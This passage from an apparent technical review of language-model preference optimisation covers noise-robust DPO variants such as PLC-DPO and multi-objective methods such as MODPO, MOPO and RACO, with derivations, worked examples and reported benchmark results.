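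This depends on margins staying small. Multiplying all three numbers by ten leaves z the same but changes the net push to +0.07, back towards the recorded label. At a margin of −2, reversed DPO has a small gradient, while the ordinary DPO that makes up 17% of the mixture has a large one in the opposite direction.

Standardising also means that each pair is judged relative to the rest, so a pair with a positive margin can still look flipped if most other margins are higher. In one test on UltraFeedback, the researchers reversed only 5% of the labels, but the flipped state had the largest share on 26% of pairs. Some of the additional pairs were presumably mislabelled in the original data, but the method would tend to flag pairs even in perfect data, because some margins will always be below the mean.

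### How well it detects flips and ties

*PLC-DPO* measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flipped share than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the method scored 0.731. The average flipped share was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for unflipped pairs. Because there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they still accounted for about 62% of the total flipped share.

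Detection was far worse when the flips fell on hard pairs. At corruption rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, AUROC was 0.293, 0.368, 0.493 and 0.592. At 5%, reversed pairs had an average flipped share of 0.074, against 0.275 for the others, so the method rated the wrong labels as more reliable than the right ones. The paper emphasises that AUROC rises with corruption, but it does not pass 0.5 until corruption is above 20%. If real annotators also make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, the figure of 0.731 is too optimistic.

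The response to ties was weaker. The researchers tested a model trained on the original data on a set in which 30% of the pairs had equal scores. The average tied share was 0.094 on those pairs and 0.084 on the others, with an AUROC of 0.619. The flipped share separated them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.659. Standardising probably explains this too. A true tie should have a margin near zero, but the tied state scores highest at the mean margin, which is positive after some training, so a margin of zero counts as mild evidence of a flip.

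Human disagreement also had a small effect on the tied share. On 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, the average tied share was 0.081 where annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most had called a tie. With samples this large, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but one or two percentage points can hardly change what the model learns from a pair.

### What each component contributes

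The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with one component removed at a time. The table shows the average win rate against standard DPO across four benchmarks.

| Version | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tied state | 57.6% |
| No running standardisation | 57.5% |
| Lower weights for doubtful pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
| No flipped state | 51.6% |
| No warm-up or confidence gate | 48.9% |

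Removing both the warm-up and the gate hurt performance most, leaving the method slightly worse than DPO. The gate is probably more important, since removing only the warm-up in a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B lowered the win rate from 58.3% to 57.9%.

The tied state contributes little, as expected from its formula. With equal starting weights, its share can never be the largest. Its share peaks at z = 0, but a pair there has zero confidence and is trained with plain DPO.

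The flipped state matters much more, and reversing labels did better than giving doubtful pairs less weight, even though the training data in this test had no added flips. Either UltraFeedback contains many natural errors, or reversed DPO helps for some other reason, perhaps by restraining overconfident margins. The ablation can't show which. The researchers also reported results on the four benchmarks where the full method showed the clearest trend, which may exaggerate the differences.

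### A model that judges its own labels

RE-PO, FA-DPO and PLC-DPO all use the model being trained to estimate which labels are wrong. If the model learns a wrong preference early, correct labels that contradict it start to look like mistakes. The method then reduces their weight or reverses them, which leaves less evidence against the wrong preference.

The labels alone cannot show which of them are wrong. If they favour response A 74% of the time, the true preference for A could be 90% with a 20% flip rate, 74% with no flips, or 10% with an 80% flip rate. A model that has every preference backwards and treats most labels as wrong can therefore fit the data perfectly. The assumption that most labels are right, together with a sensible starting model, rules out this reversed solution. Cao and colleagues start η at 0.9 and use models that have already learned to follow instructions. They warn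 that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

PLC-DPO has several safeguards of its own:

- The frozen reference model anchors every margin.
- The three shares count as constants when the method computes the gradient, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing its verdict on a label.
- The warm-up and confidence gate hold back corrections while the evidence is weak.

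The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. With 20% of labels flipped, extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734. A later start should have improved detection if early errors were reinforcing themselves, so this is fair evidence that they were not. It is weaker evidence against a mistaken preference that the model would still hold after a longer warm-up.

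On 8,000 pairs without added flips, a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and PLC-DPO's flipped share also predicted those disagreements, with an AUROC of 0.779. The two models may share biases, such as favouring long answers. Most of the paper's win rates also come from this reward model's judgements, so a shared error would inflate both the AUROC and the win rates.

Clean labels from outside would avoid the circularity of relying on the model's own verdicts, but a few may not be enough. Qu and colleagues compared their consistency objective, which relies on those verdicts, with one that used clean labels to learn the pair weights. The clean labels gave a higher win rate in only two of six settings, and by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences.

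The existing theorems avoid the circularity by assuming that either the preferences or the noise estimates are already correct. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's preference probabilities are correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that FA-DPO learns the correct preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and learns the flip probabilities if the preferences are right. In training, both start out wrong, and each estimate depends on the other.

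PLC-DPO is even harder to analyse. Its three shares are not probabilities from a stated model of how labels arise, so there is no likelihood for training to maximise and no true value for the shares to approach. Bounding its errors would require tracking how the model, the running mean and the gate change together, which *PLC-DPO* leaves to future work.

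## Combining preference dimensions with fixed weights

Even an error-free label can hide a disagreement between preference dimensions. If one response is more helpful and the other is safer, the label depends on how much weight each dimension gets, but it doesn't record those weights. Developers who have separate judgements for each dimension can set the weights themselves, but how they combine the judgements affects what the model learns.

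### What one label hides

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the source of training data for many DPO experiments, keeps a separate score for each preference dimension. The dataset contains four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with all four responses in view. In a separate step, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score.

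The two kinds of score can favour different responses, as these invented figures show.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 7 |

The average favours B because it gives each aspect a weight of 25%. With weights of 35% each on instruction-following and helpfulness, and 15% each on truthfulness and honesty, A would score 4.40 and B 3.95. The overall score also involves some weighting of this kind, but the weights are unknown.

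Such reversals are common in the real data. On the model card for Notus, a small chat model, dvilasuero reported that switching from the overall score to the average of the four ratings changed the chosen response in about half of all cases. Two unrelated rankings of four responses would pick the same winner a quarter of the time, so agreement on half is weak. A bug that gave some responses with scathing critiques an overall score of 10 explains a little of the difference, but the Notus team had narrowed this down to about 2,000 examples, at most 3% of the prompts. Ties between averages probably explain more. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a list of curated datasets, includes the averaged version.

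Cui and colleagues trained reward models on each of the two kinds of score, along with other datasets. Averaged aspect scores gave a mean accuracy of 71.0% on four sets of human preferences, against 69.9% for overall scores. About three quarters of the gap came from one set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Aspect scores may have done better because separate criteria are more precise, or because GPT-4 compared the four responses directly when it gave them.

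None of UltraFeedback's four aspects is safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random pairs from a version of the dataset with one label per pair. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety judgements agreed on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. A model trained on these labels therefore learns almost nothing about which response is safer.

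### Merged labels, summed losses and averaged models

Let r_k be the reward in dimension k and w_k its objective weight. Most methods aim for the model that is best for the weighted sum

R(x, y) = Σ w_k r_k(x, y)

while staying close to the reference model. For responses A and B, let d_k be the reward of A minus the reward of B in dimension k. The best model's implicit reward equals R, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, so its margin in favour of A is

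m = Σ w_k d_k

Three simple methods approximate this margin in different ways.

The simplest method is to merge the judgements before training. As a baseline on UltraFeedback, *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) adds up the four aspect scores, labels the response with the higher total as chosen, and runs ordinary DPO. DPO would learn the correct margin from merged labels if each label were drawn at random, with A winning with probability σ(Σ w_k d_k). But always choosing the higher total gives the same label for totals of 16 and 15 as for 20 and 4, and in both cases the margin that minimises DPO's loss is infinite. Soft labels could preserve the difference, but they would require converting the ratings into probabilities. Changing the weights also means relabelling the data.

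Loss weighting keeps a separate set of labels for each dimension and minimises a weighted sum of DPO losses:

loss = Σ w_k · (average DPO loss on the labels for dimension k)

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes combining preference dimensions with fixed weights as a standard baseline. Developers can get the same effect by mixing the datasets in proportion to the weights.

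However, this loss does not have the same optimum as the weighted reward. Suppose annotators compare A and B on every dimension, and the labels for dimension k favour A with probability σ(d_k), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The summed loss is then lowest where

σ(m) = Σ w_k σ(d_k)

Summing losses therefore averages probabilities, while the weighted reward averages the differences in reward. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so the results can have opposite signs. Suppose A is slightly more helpful (d = +1) but far more dangerous (d = −6), with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The weighted reward gives a margin of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, in favour of B. The average probability is 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.002 ≈ 0.585, which gives a margin of +0.34, in favour of A. Making A even more dangerous would barely change the second result, because A's chance of winning on safety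 is already close to zero. With two equally weighted dimensions, the two margins always have the same sign but can differ in size.

If the datasets cover different prompts, the weights can have no effect. Multiplying a pair's loss by a constant doesn't change the margin that minimises it, so a flexible enough model would reach a margin of d_k on every pair from dimension k, whatever the weights. In practice the weights have some effect because the network shares parameters across prompts. Huang and colleagues criticise the summed loss on similar grounds, since no example trains the model to satisfy both dimensions at once.

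*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar objection to a method that sums DPO losses over several reference models, because that sum also does not come from any reward objective with a KL penalty.

The third method, DPO soups, combines the dimensions after training. A developer trains one model per dimension from the same starting point, then averages their parameters:

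θ = Σ w_k θ_k

This adapts rewarded soups, a method that merges models trained with reinforcement learning on different rewards. Changing the weighting then requires averaging the models again, but not retraining them.

In theory, the quantity to average is the log-probability of each response. The ideal model for dimension k is proportional to π_ref · e^(r_k/β). Raising each of these models to the power w_k and multiplying them gives

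∏ π_k^(w_k) ∝ π_ref · e^((Σ w_k r_k)/β)

which is exactly the best model for the weighted reward. Averaging parameters gives the same answer only if log-probabilities, before normalisation, change linearly with the parameters. That may be roughly true for small changes to a network, but nothing guarantees it. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, point out that soups rely on this assumption. Multi-objective decoding (MOD) mixes the models' next-token probabilities instead, which is closer to the formula, but it has to run every model for every token.

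### The derivation of MODPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derived a loss that does have the same optimum as the weighted reward. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), uses preference labels from one dimension, k, and reward models for the others. It starts from the RLHF objective with the weighted reward:

maximise E[w_k r_k(x, y) + Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

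DPO's derivation applies unchanged to R and expresses it in terms of its optimal model, π_w:

R(x, y) = β log [π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO would now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. That isn't possible here, because no annotator compared the responses on R. The labels compare them on dimension k alone, so the next step is to write R as w_k r_k plus the other terms and solve for r_k:

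r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) · [β log (π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) − Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x, y)]

The probability of a label in dimension k depends only on the difference between two values of r_k for the same prompt, so the partition function Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. With the model in training in place of π_w, that difference is

m/w_k − offset

where m is the usual DPO margin and

offset = Σ_{j≠k} (w_j/w_k) · [r_j(chosen) − r_j(rejected)]

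The loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label:

loss = −log σ(m/w_k − offset)

If dimension k has all the weight, the offset is zero and the method is ordinary DPO. Zhou and colleagues' implementation adds only two lines of code to DPO. They also proved that the substitution loses no generality, as Rafailov and colleagues had done for DPO.

MODPO can even work without any preference labels, by using coin flips in their place. Suppose a developer has reward models for every dimension and trains on random labels with

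loss = −log σ(m − [R(chosen) − R(rejected)])

The labels are random, so half of them favour A and the average loss is lowest where σ(m − [R(A) − R(B)]) = ½. This happens when the margin m equals the difference in weighted reward, R(A) − R(B). The preference therefore comes entirely from the reward models.

### One pair with equal weights

Suppose 75% of helpfulness labels favour response A over response B. A's helpfulness reward is then higher than B's by log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. A reward model for harmlessness scores A two points lower than B. Each dimension has a weight of ½.

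For a label that favours A, the offset is (0.5/0.5) × (−2) = −2, and the loss is

−log σ(2m + 2)

Averaged over the labels, the loss is lowest where σ(2m + 2) = 0.75, so

2m + 2 = 1.10, which gives m = −0.45

The difference in weighted reward between A and B is 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.45, so the model learns to prefer B, the response that most of the labels rejected. With β = 0.1, the gap in log-ratios is −4.5, which makes A about 90 times less likely relative to B than it was under the reference model.

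The next table compares MODPO with loss weighting at different weights on helpfulness, assuming that harmlessness labels follow the same reward difference of −2.

| Weight on helpfulness | MODPO's offset | Best margin, MODPO | Best margin, loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8.0 | −1.38 | −1.12 |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The offset can overturn a majority of labels because it changes how much each label contributes to the gradient. At the start of training, with equal weights, each label for A pushes the margin up with a strength of 2σ(−2) ≈ 0.24, and each label for B pushes it down with a strength of 2σ(2) ≈ 1.76. A label for B therefore has about seven times the effect, so the labels for B outweigh those for A even when there are three times as many for A.

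This correction is less direct when each pair has only one label. If that label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows towards infinity, however negative the offset is, so it always pushes the margin up, though less strongly than in DPO. The model has to learn from other pairs to avoid responses like A. In those pairs, the more helpful response is also the safer one, and the label has a stronger effect.

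### Errors and scales in the offset

The derivation assumes the reward models for the other dimensions are correct. If a reward model estimates a difference of d′ instead of d, the best margin is wrong by w_j(d′ − d). In the worked pair, an estimate of −1 instead of −2 would give a margin of +0.05, and the model would learn to prefer the more harmful response. Reinforcement learning depends on the reward model in the same way, and it also lets the language model generate new responses that exploit the errors. MODPO scores only responses already in the dataset, which should limit this problem but not remove it.

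The rewards also need compatible units. Doubling every score from a reward model changes the offset as much as doubling that dimension's weight, so equal weights mean little unless a difference of 1 is comparable in both dimensions. For their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on harmlessness with DPO and used its implicit reward. Differences in this reward are log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so they have the same units as the helpfulness labels.

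Reward models from other sources may not be on the same scale as the preference labels. When *AMoPO* (2025) compared its method with MODPO, it set the weight to 0.5 and took the other rewards from ArmoRM, a public reward model that scores several dimensions. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, report ArmoRM averages between 0.62 and 0.71 for helpfulness and correctness, before and after training. On such a scale, responses may differ by only a few tenths of a point, while preference labels often imply differences of 1 or 2. Without rescaling, the labelled dimension would count for much more than half.

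### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so their results are dated. For each method, they trained models with several weightings of the two preference dimensions and plotted the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither dimension can improve without the other getting worse. A better method has a front further out in both directions.

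The safety test used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues first replaced the human labels with labels generated by two public reward models. They used the same reward models to score the results, so they knew the true objective. They trained a reproduction of Alpaca at six weightings, with β set to 0.1 and 0.5.

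MODPO had a better Pareto front than DPO soups and loss weighting at both values of β. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of its advantage over loss weighting to learning one dimension at a time instead of from two noisy sets of labels at once. The difference between averaging probabilities and averaging rewards may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

MODPO did at least as well overall as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. It was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to achieve with reinforcement learning because the model only has to refuse to answer. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, but at that setting it also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

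With the original human labels, MODPO again produced a better Pareto front than reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because asking GPT-4 how well a response answered a dangerous question violated its content policy.

The other task was long-form question answering, in which LLaMA-7B wrote answers based on Wikipedia passages. Zhou and colleagues combined overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO beat reinforcement learning in all three combinations at a similar distance from the reference model. The gap was clearest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models give only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these coarse scores made reinforcement learning noisier.

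The question-answering results are weaker evidence because the reward models used in training also scored the answers, so a model that exploited the reward models' errors would have done well. When overall preference had a low weight, some models learned to copy passages from the source, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes and omissions.

All of the main tests combined two dimensions. In a smaller test with three (relevance, factuality and overall preference), MODPO produced a much better Pareto front than reinforcement learning did. None of the experiments had people judge the outputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine as a weighted sum, and even when they do, fixed weights may not reach every trade-off.

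### One training run for each weighting

MODPO used much less compute than reinforcement learning. Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning, and training one question-answering model took 9.4 hours, compared with 34.0. These figures exclude the offset's reward model, which requires additional compute but can be reused for every weighting.

Each weighting still needs its own training run. Six safety models would take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning. DPO soups avoid a separate run for each weighting by training only one model per dimension.

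Tsoi and Dönmez tested a compromise that averages MODPO models trained at neighbouring weightings. They first repeated Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment with Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset. As in the original experiment, the models became more helpful and less harmless as the weight on helpfulness rose. They trained only one model at each weighting, so the repetition doesn't show how much results vary by chance.

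For weightings between the ones they had trained, they then averaged the parameters of the two nearest models and compared the result with a model trained directly at that weighting. On average, the scores differed by 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness. When they used only the nearest model, the differences were 1.06 and 2.32. Averaging therefore matched the directly trained models more closely on harmlessness, but not on helpfulness. At a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the averaged model's helpfulness score was far from the directly trained model's.

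Another way to avoid repeated training is to write the weights into the prompt and train one model to follow them. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on Llama-2-7B, concentrating training on the weightings on which the model performed worst. Their method, MAESTRO, took 8.95 GPU hours on BeaverTails, compared with 18.5 for two-model soups and 102 for separate reinforcement learning runs at 11 weightings. MAESTRO's Pareto front matched or exceeded that of the separate runs.

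Lee and colleagues didn't test MODPO. At 4.0 hours per model, training MODPO for 11 weightings would take 44 hours, but this comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ. MODPO's short training time per model is therefore most useful to a developer who needs one or two fixed weightings. For a wide range of weightings, a single model that takes the weights as input may need less training time, even with reinforcement learning.

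### Reruns on newer models

Later researchers have mostly used MODPO as a baseline for their own methods. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Mistral-7B on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in sequence. They measured the share of harmless responses to dangerous requests, the win rate on general instructions, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The table gives the three percentages in that order.

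| Model and dataset | DPO | MODPO | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 / 70.9 / 67.0 | 56.5 / 71.4 / 65.8 | 56.2 / 60.0 / 64.6 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 / 72.9 / 66.5 | 71.0 / 69.4 / 62.1 | 56.9 / 61.2 / 58.9 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 / 72.9 / 66.6 | 58.1 / 73.4 / 60.0 | 34.2 / 71.9 / 61.1 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 71.4 / 61.6 / 59.3 | 54.0 / 59.8 / 59.9 |

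MODPO was more harmless than DPO in every row, by 4 to 32 percentage points, but less truthful, by 1 to 7 points. Its better average therefore comes from a different trade-off between the dimensions. Soups had a lower average than DPO in three of the four rows.

In another table in the same paper, where the only dimensions were harmlessness and helpfulness, the result was reversed, and MODPO was more helpful but less harmless than DPO. On SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, MODPO had a helpfulness win rate of 68.0%, compared with 60.2% for DPO, and 48.5% of its responses were harmless, compared with 71.2%. Each method has only one result per setting, so these could be different points on similar fronts. A fair comparison would vary the weights for each method, as Zhou and colleagues did.

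Huang and colleagues reuse Lin and colleagues' three-dimension figures for these baselines, so their paper does not independently confirm those results. Huang and colleagues also add a test in which they trained Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness data at the same time.

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
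| MOD | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |

MODPO beat mixed-data DPO, soups and MOD on both dimensions, which is stronger evidence in its favour than a higher average would be. MOD also beat soups on both, as expected if averaging probabilities (MOD) is closer to the theoretical optimum than averaging parameters (soups). MO-ODPO, a 2025 method, writes the weights into the prompt and applies DPO to responses the model generates during training. It was far more harmless than MODPO but less helpful. The harmlessness test consists of dangerous requests, so a model can score well on it by refusing too readily.

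Tsoi and Dönmez also used MODPO to combine helpfulness with other dimensions, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. On HelpSteer, which has human scores, pairing helpfulness with correctness or coherence improved both dimensions at every weight they tried. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the helpfulness score rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. When they reversed the sign of the verbosity offset, the model favoured shorter responses, but no weighting improved both concision and helpfulness.

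On UltraFeedback, MODPO lowered the score on the second dimension at every weight, whether that dimension was honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The models also wrote up to about 970 words per response, and more than 95% of responses repeated a four-token phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses with limits on repetition, the average length fell by 59% and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same limits barely changed the scores on HelpSteer. Much of the apparent trade-off between dimensions on UltraFeedback therefore came from how the models generated text, or from how ArmoRM scored repetitive answers. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because ArmoRM judged both sets of responses.

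## Handling dimensions that conflict

When two preference dimensions favour different responses, the objective weights decide which response the model learns to prefer. If the model can represent any distribution over responses, weights can reach all of the best trade-offs, though a common objection is that no set of weights can reach some of them. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* and set minimum levels for the secondary dimensions instead.

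### Can weights reach the whole Pareto front?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. No weighting of the two dimensions selects C, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise and neither A nor B beats it on both. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the weighted rewards of A and B are w and 1 − w. At least one of these is always 0.5 or more, while C's weighted reward is always 0.4.

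A language model can choose its responses at random, though. If it gives A half the time and B half the time, it averages 0.5 on both dimensions, which is better than C. So C is not on the Pareto front of average rewards, and it doesn't matter that no choice of weights leads to it.

The general argument works the same way. The average reward in dimension k is

J_k(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r_k(x, y)

which is linear in the model's probabilities. Take any two models and answer each prompt with one or the other at random. The mixture's average rewards lie exactly on the straight line between those of the two models. Its KL divergence from the reference model is no greater than the average of theirs, because KL is convex. Mixing therefore fills in any dent in the front. At every point on a front without dents, one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with more dimensions) that has all the achievable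 outcomes on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point is optimal.

The KL penalty also breaks ties. Without it, every mixture of A and B is equally good at w = 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, the only optimal model answers A 42% of the time, B 42% and C 16%. This model averages 0.48 on both dimensions and stays closer to the reference than a model that always answers C.

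Lee and colleagues note that, conversely, if every dimension has a positive weight, the best model for the weighted reward is always on the Pareto front. If a dimension has zero weight, it may be possible to improve the resulting model in that dimension without making it worse in the others.

The argument can fail in practice. A single network may be unable to represent the mixture of two others, so its own front can have dents. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the randomness. Optimisation can also make a trade-off hard to reach even when the right weights exist. With β = 0.01, almost the whole trade-off lies within a narrow band of weights. A and B are equally likely at w = 0.5, but A is about 22,000 times as likely at w = 0.55.

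A developer may also care about individual responses as well as averages. The random model gives half of its users a harmful answer and the other half a useless one, and the developer might prefer C every time. The developer can then train directly on a different reward, such as the lower of a response's two scores, which is 0.4 for C and 0 for A and B. No weighted sum of the original rewards can reproduce this reward. Maximising the lower of the two *averages* needs no new reward, because that optimum lies on the ordinary front and some set of weights reaches it.

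### MOPO's counterexample

Agnihotri and colleagues support their objection with toy problems in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. They trained a small network with DPO on labels from each reward alone, on pairs where both rewards agreed, and on labels from a weighted sum of the two. All the resulting models missed large parts of the Pareto front. Maximising the first reward while requiring a minimum level of the second came close to the front.

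The first problem uses the rewards

r₁ = e^x + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y²

Here weights reach every trade-off, even without random choice. The first reward is highest at y = ¼ and the second at y = 0, so the front consists of the responses in between. For a weight w on r₁, the best response satisfies

w · (1/(2√y) − 1) = 2(1 − w)y

As w rises from 0 to 1, the solution moves smoothly from 0 to ¼ and is about 0.15 at w = 0.5. A model trained at one weighting gives only one of these points, but so does a constrained model with one minimum.

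The second problem is a better challenge. Its rewards are

r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x)/(1 + y))

Both rewards curve upwards in y, so for any weights the best single response to a prompt is 0 or 1. The constrained baseline can choose an intermediate value because it picks one response per prompt. At x = 0.5, the response y = 0.5 earns rewards of 1 and 0, but choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability earns averages of 1.25 and 0.06, both higher. The example shows a limit of weights for models that always give the same answer to a prompt, but it does not affect the argument for unrestricted models.

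The paper's appendix also contains a formal proof, but it concerns averaging the parameters of separately trained models, as DPO soups do. It shows that there may be no average that matches the best model for a weighted reward. Training directly on that reward, as MODPO does, avoids the problem.

### MOPO: minimum levels in place of weights

Multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO), the method that Agnihotri and colleagues propose, maximises the win probability on a primary dimension, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ, while keeping the win probability on each secondary dimension above a limit b_k. Write p(y) for the average probability that response y beats a comparison response on the primary dimension, and q_k(y) for the same probability on secondary dimension k. The solution is

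π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^((p(y) + Σ λ_k q_k(y))/τ)

Training adjusts the Lagrange multipliers λ_k. Each λ_k rises when dimension k is below its limit and falls, though never below zero, when dimension k is above it. The formula is the standard optimum for a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the primary dimension and λ_k on each of the others. MOPO therefore still uses weights, but finds them automatically, and its solution confirms the argument above.

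Suppose response A has win probabilities of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.30 for harmlessness, and B has 0.35 and 0.70. The reference model gives them equal probability, and τ is 0.1. The table shows the effect of different limits on harmlessness.

| Limit on harmlessness | λ | Equivalent weight on harmlessness | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 25% |

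A small change in weight has a large effect here, so a limit may be more convenient to use. Agnihotri and colleagues similarly ask what being "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. They also tested limits on response length, which is naturally expressed as a range, and the mean lengths stayed within the range they set.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Make a pessimistic estimate of the win probability on each secondary dimension, to allow for error in a finite dataset.
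2. Raise or lower each λ_k by comparing this estimate with the limit.
3. Use the formula to compute how much more or less likely each response in the dataset should become.
4. Train the model to imitate the responses, weighted by these ratios.

In its practical version, MOPO resets each limit at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of the level that a recent version of the model reached, so the developer doesn't choose the limits directly. These limits guard against sudden drops, but a dimension could still decline a little at every reset. A developer who needs a firm minimum for safety would have to hold that limit constant. MOPO also replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model being trained, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point.

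The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024. For Zephyr-7B, reward models scored the responses on three dimensions. The baselines included Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which writes target scores into the prompt, and PARM, a reward model that takes the preference weights as input and guides generation.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
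| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where the dimensions agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat MODPO on every dimension. The cause could be its automatic choice of weights, its imitation loss or its moving reference model, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point. The table compares only rewards, so it can't separate these explanations. The limits of linear weighting can't explain the difference, because both methods are designed to reach a weighted optimum.

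### Changing the gradient instead of the loss

With loss weighting, a step along the weighted gradient can raise the loss of a dimension with a low weight even when another direction would lower every loss. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RACO, a method that needs no reward models. RACO keeps the weights and a separate DPO loss for each dimension, but changes how the gradients combine.

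RACO adapts an earlier method from multi-task learning, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). For each batch, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the DPO gradient g_i for each dimension and their weighted sum, g₀ = Σ w_i g_i.
2. Find proportions p_i, adding to 1, that minimise G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ p_i g_i. This identifies the correction that most helps whichever dimension would improve least.
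3. Reduce any p_i that exceeds its objective weight w_i to w_i.
4. Add a correction of length c‖g₀‖ in the direction of the resulting mixture to g₀, and use the sum as the gradient.

The number c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues added step 3, the clipping. Without clipping, the correction can favour a dimension that the developer considers less important.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for conciseness, and the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), which point in largely opposite directions. The weighted gradient is (0.28, 0.24). With c = 0.8, step 2 gives proportions of 0.36 and 0.64, and clipping reduces the 0.64 to 0.4. The next table shows how fast each loss falls for a small step, where a negative number means the loss rises.

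| Gradient | Fall in quality loss | Fall in conciseness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| CAGrad | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RACO (with clipping) | 0.33 | 0.06 |

CAGrad ignores the developer's weights and improves both dimensions equally. RACO also improves both, but favours quality. Chen and colleagues prove that with two dimensions, clipping never reduces the guaranteed fall in the weighted loss at each step, and can increase it.

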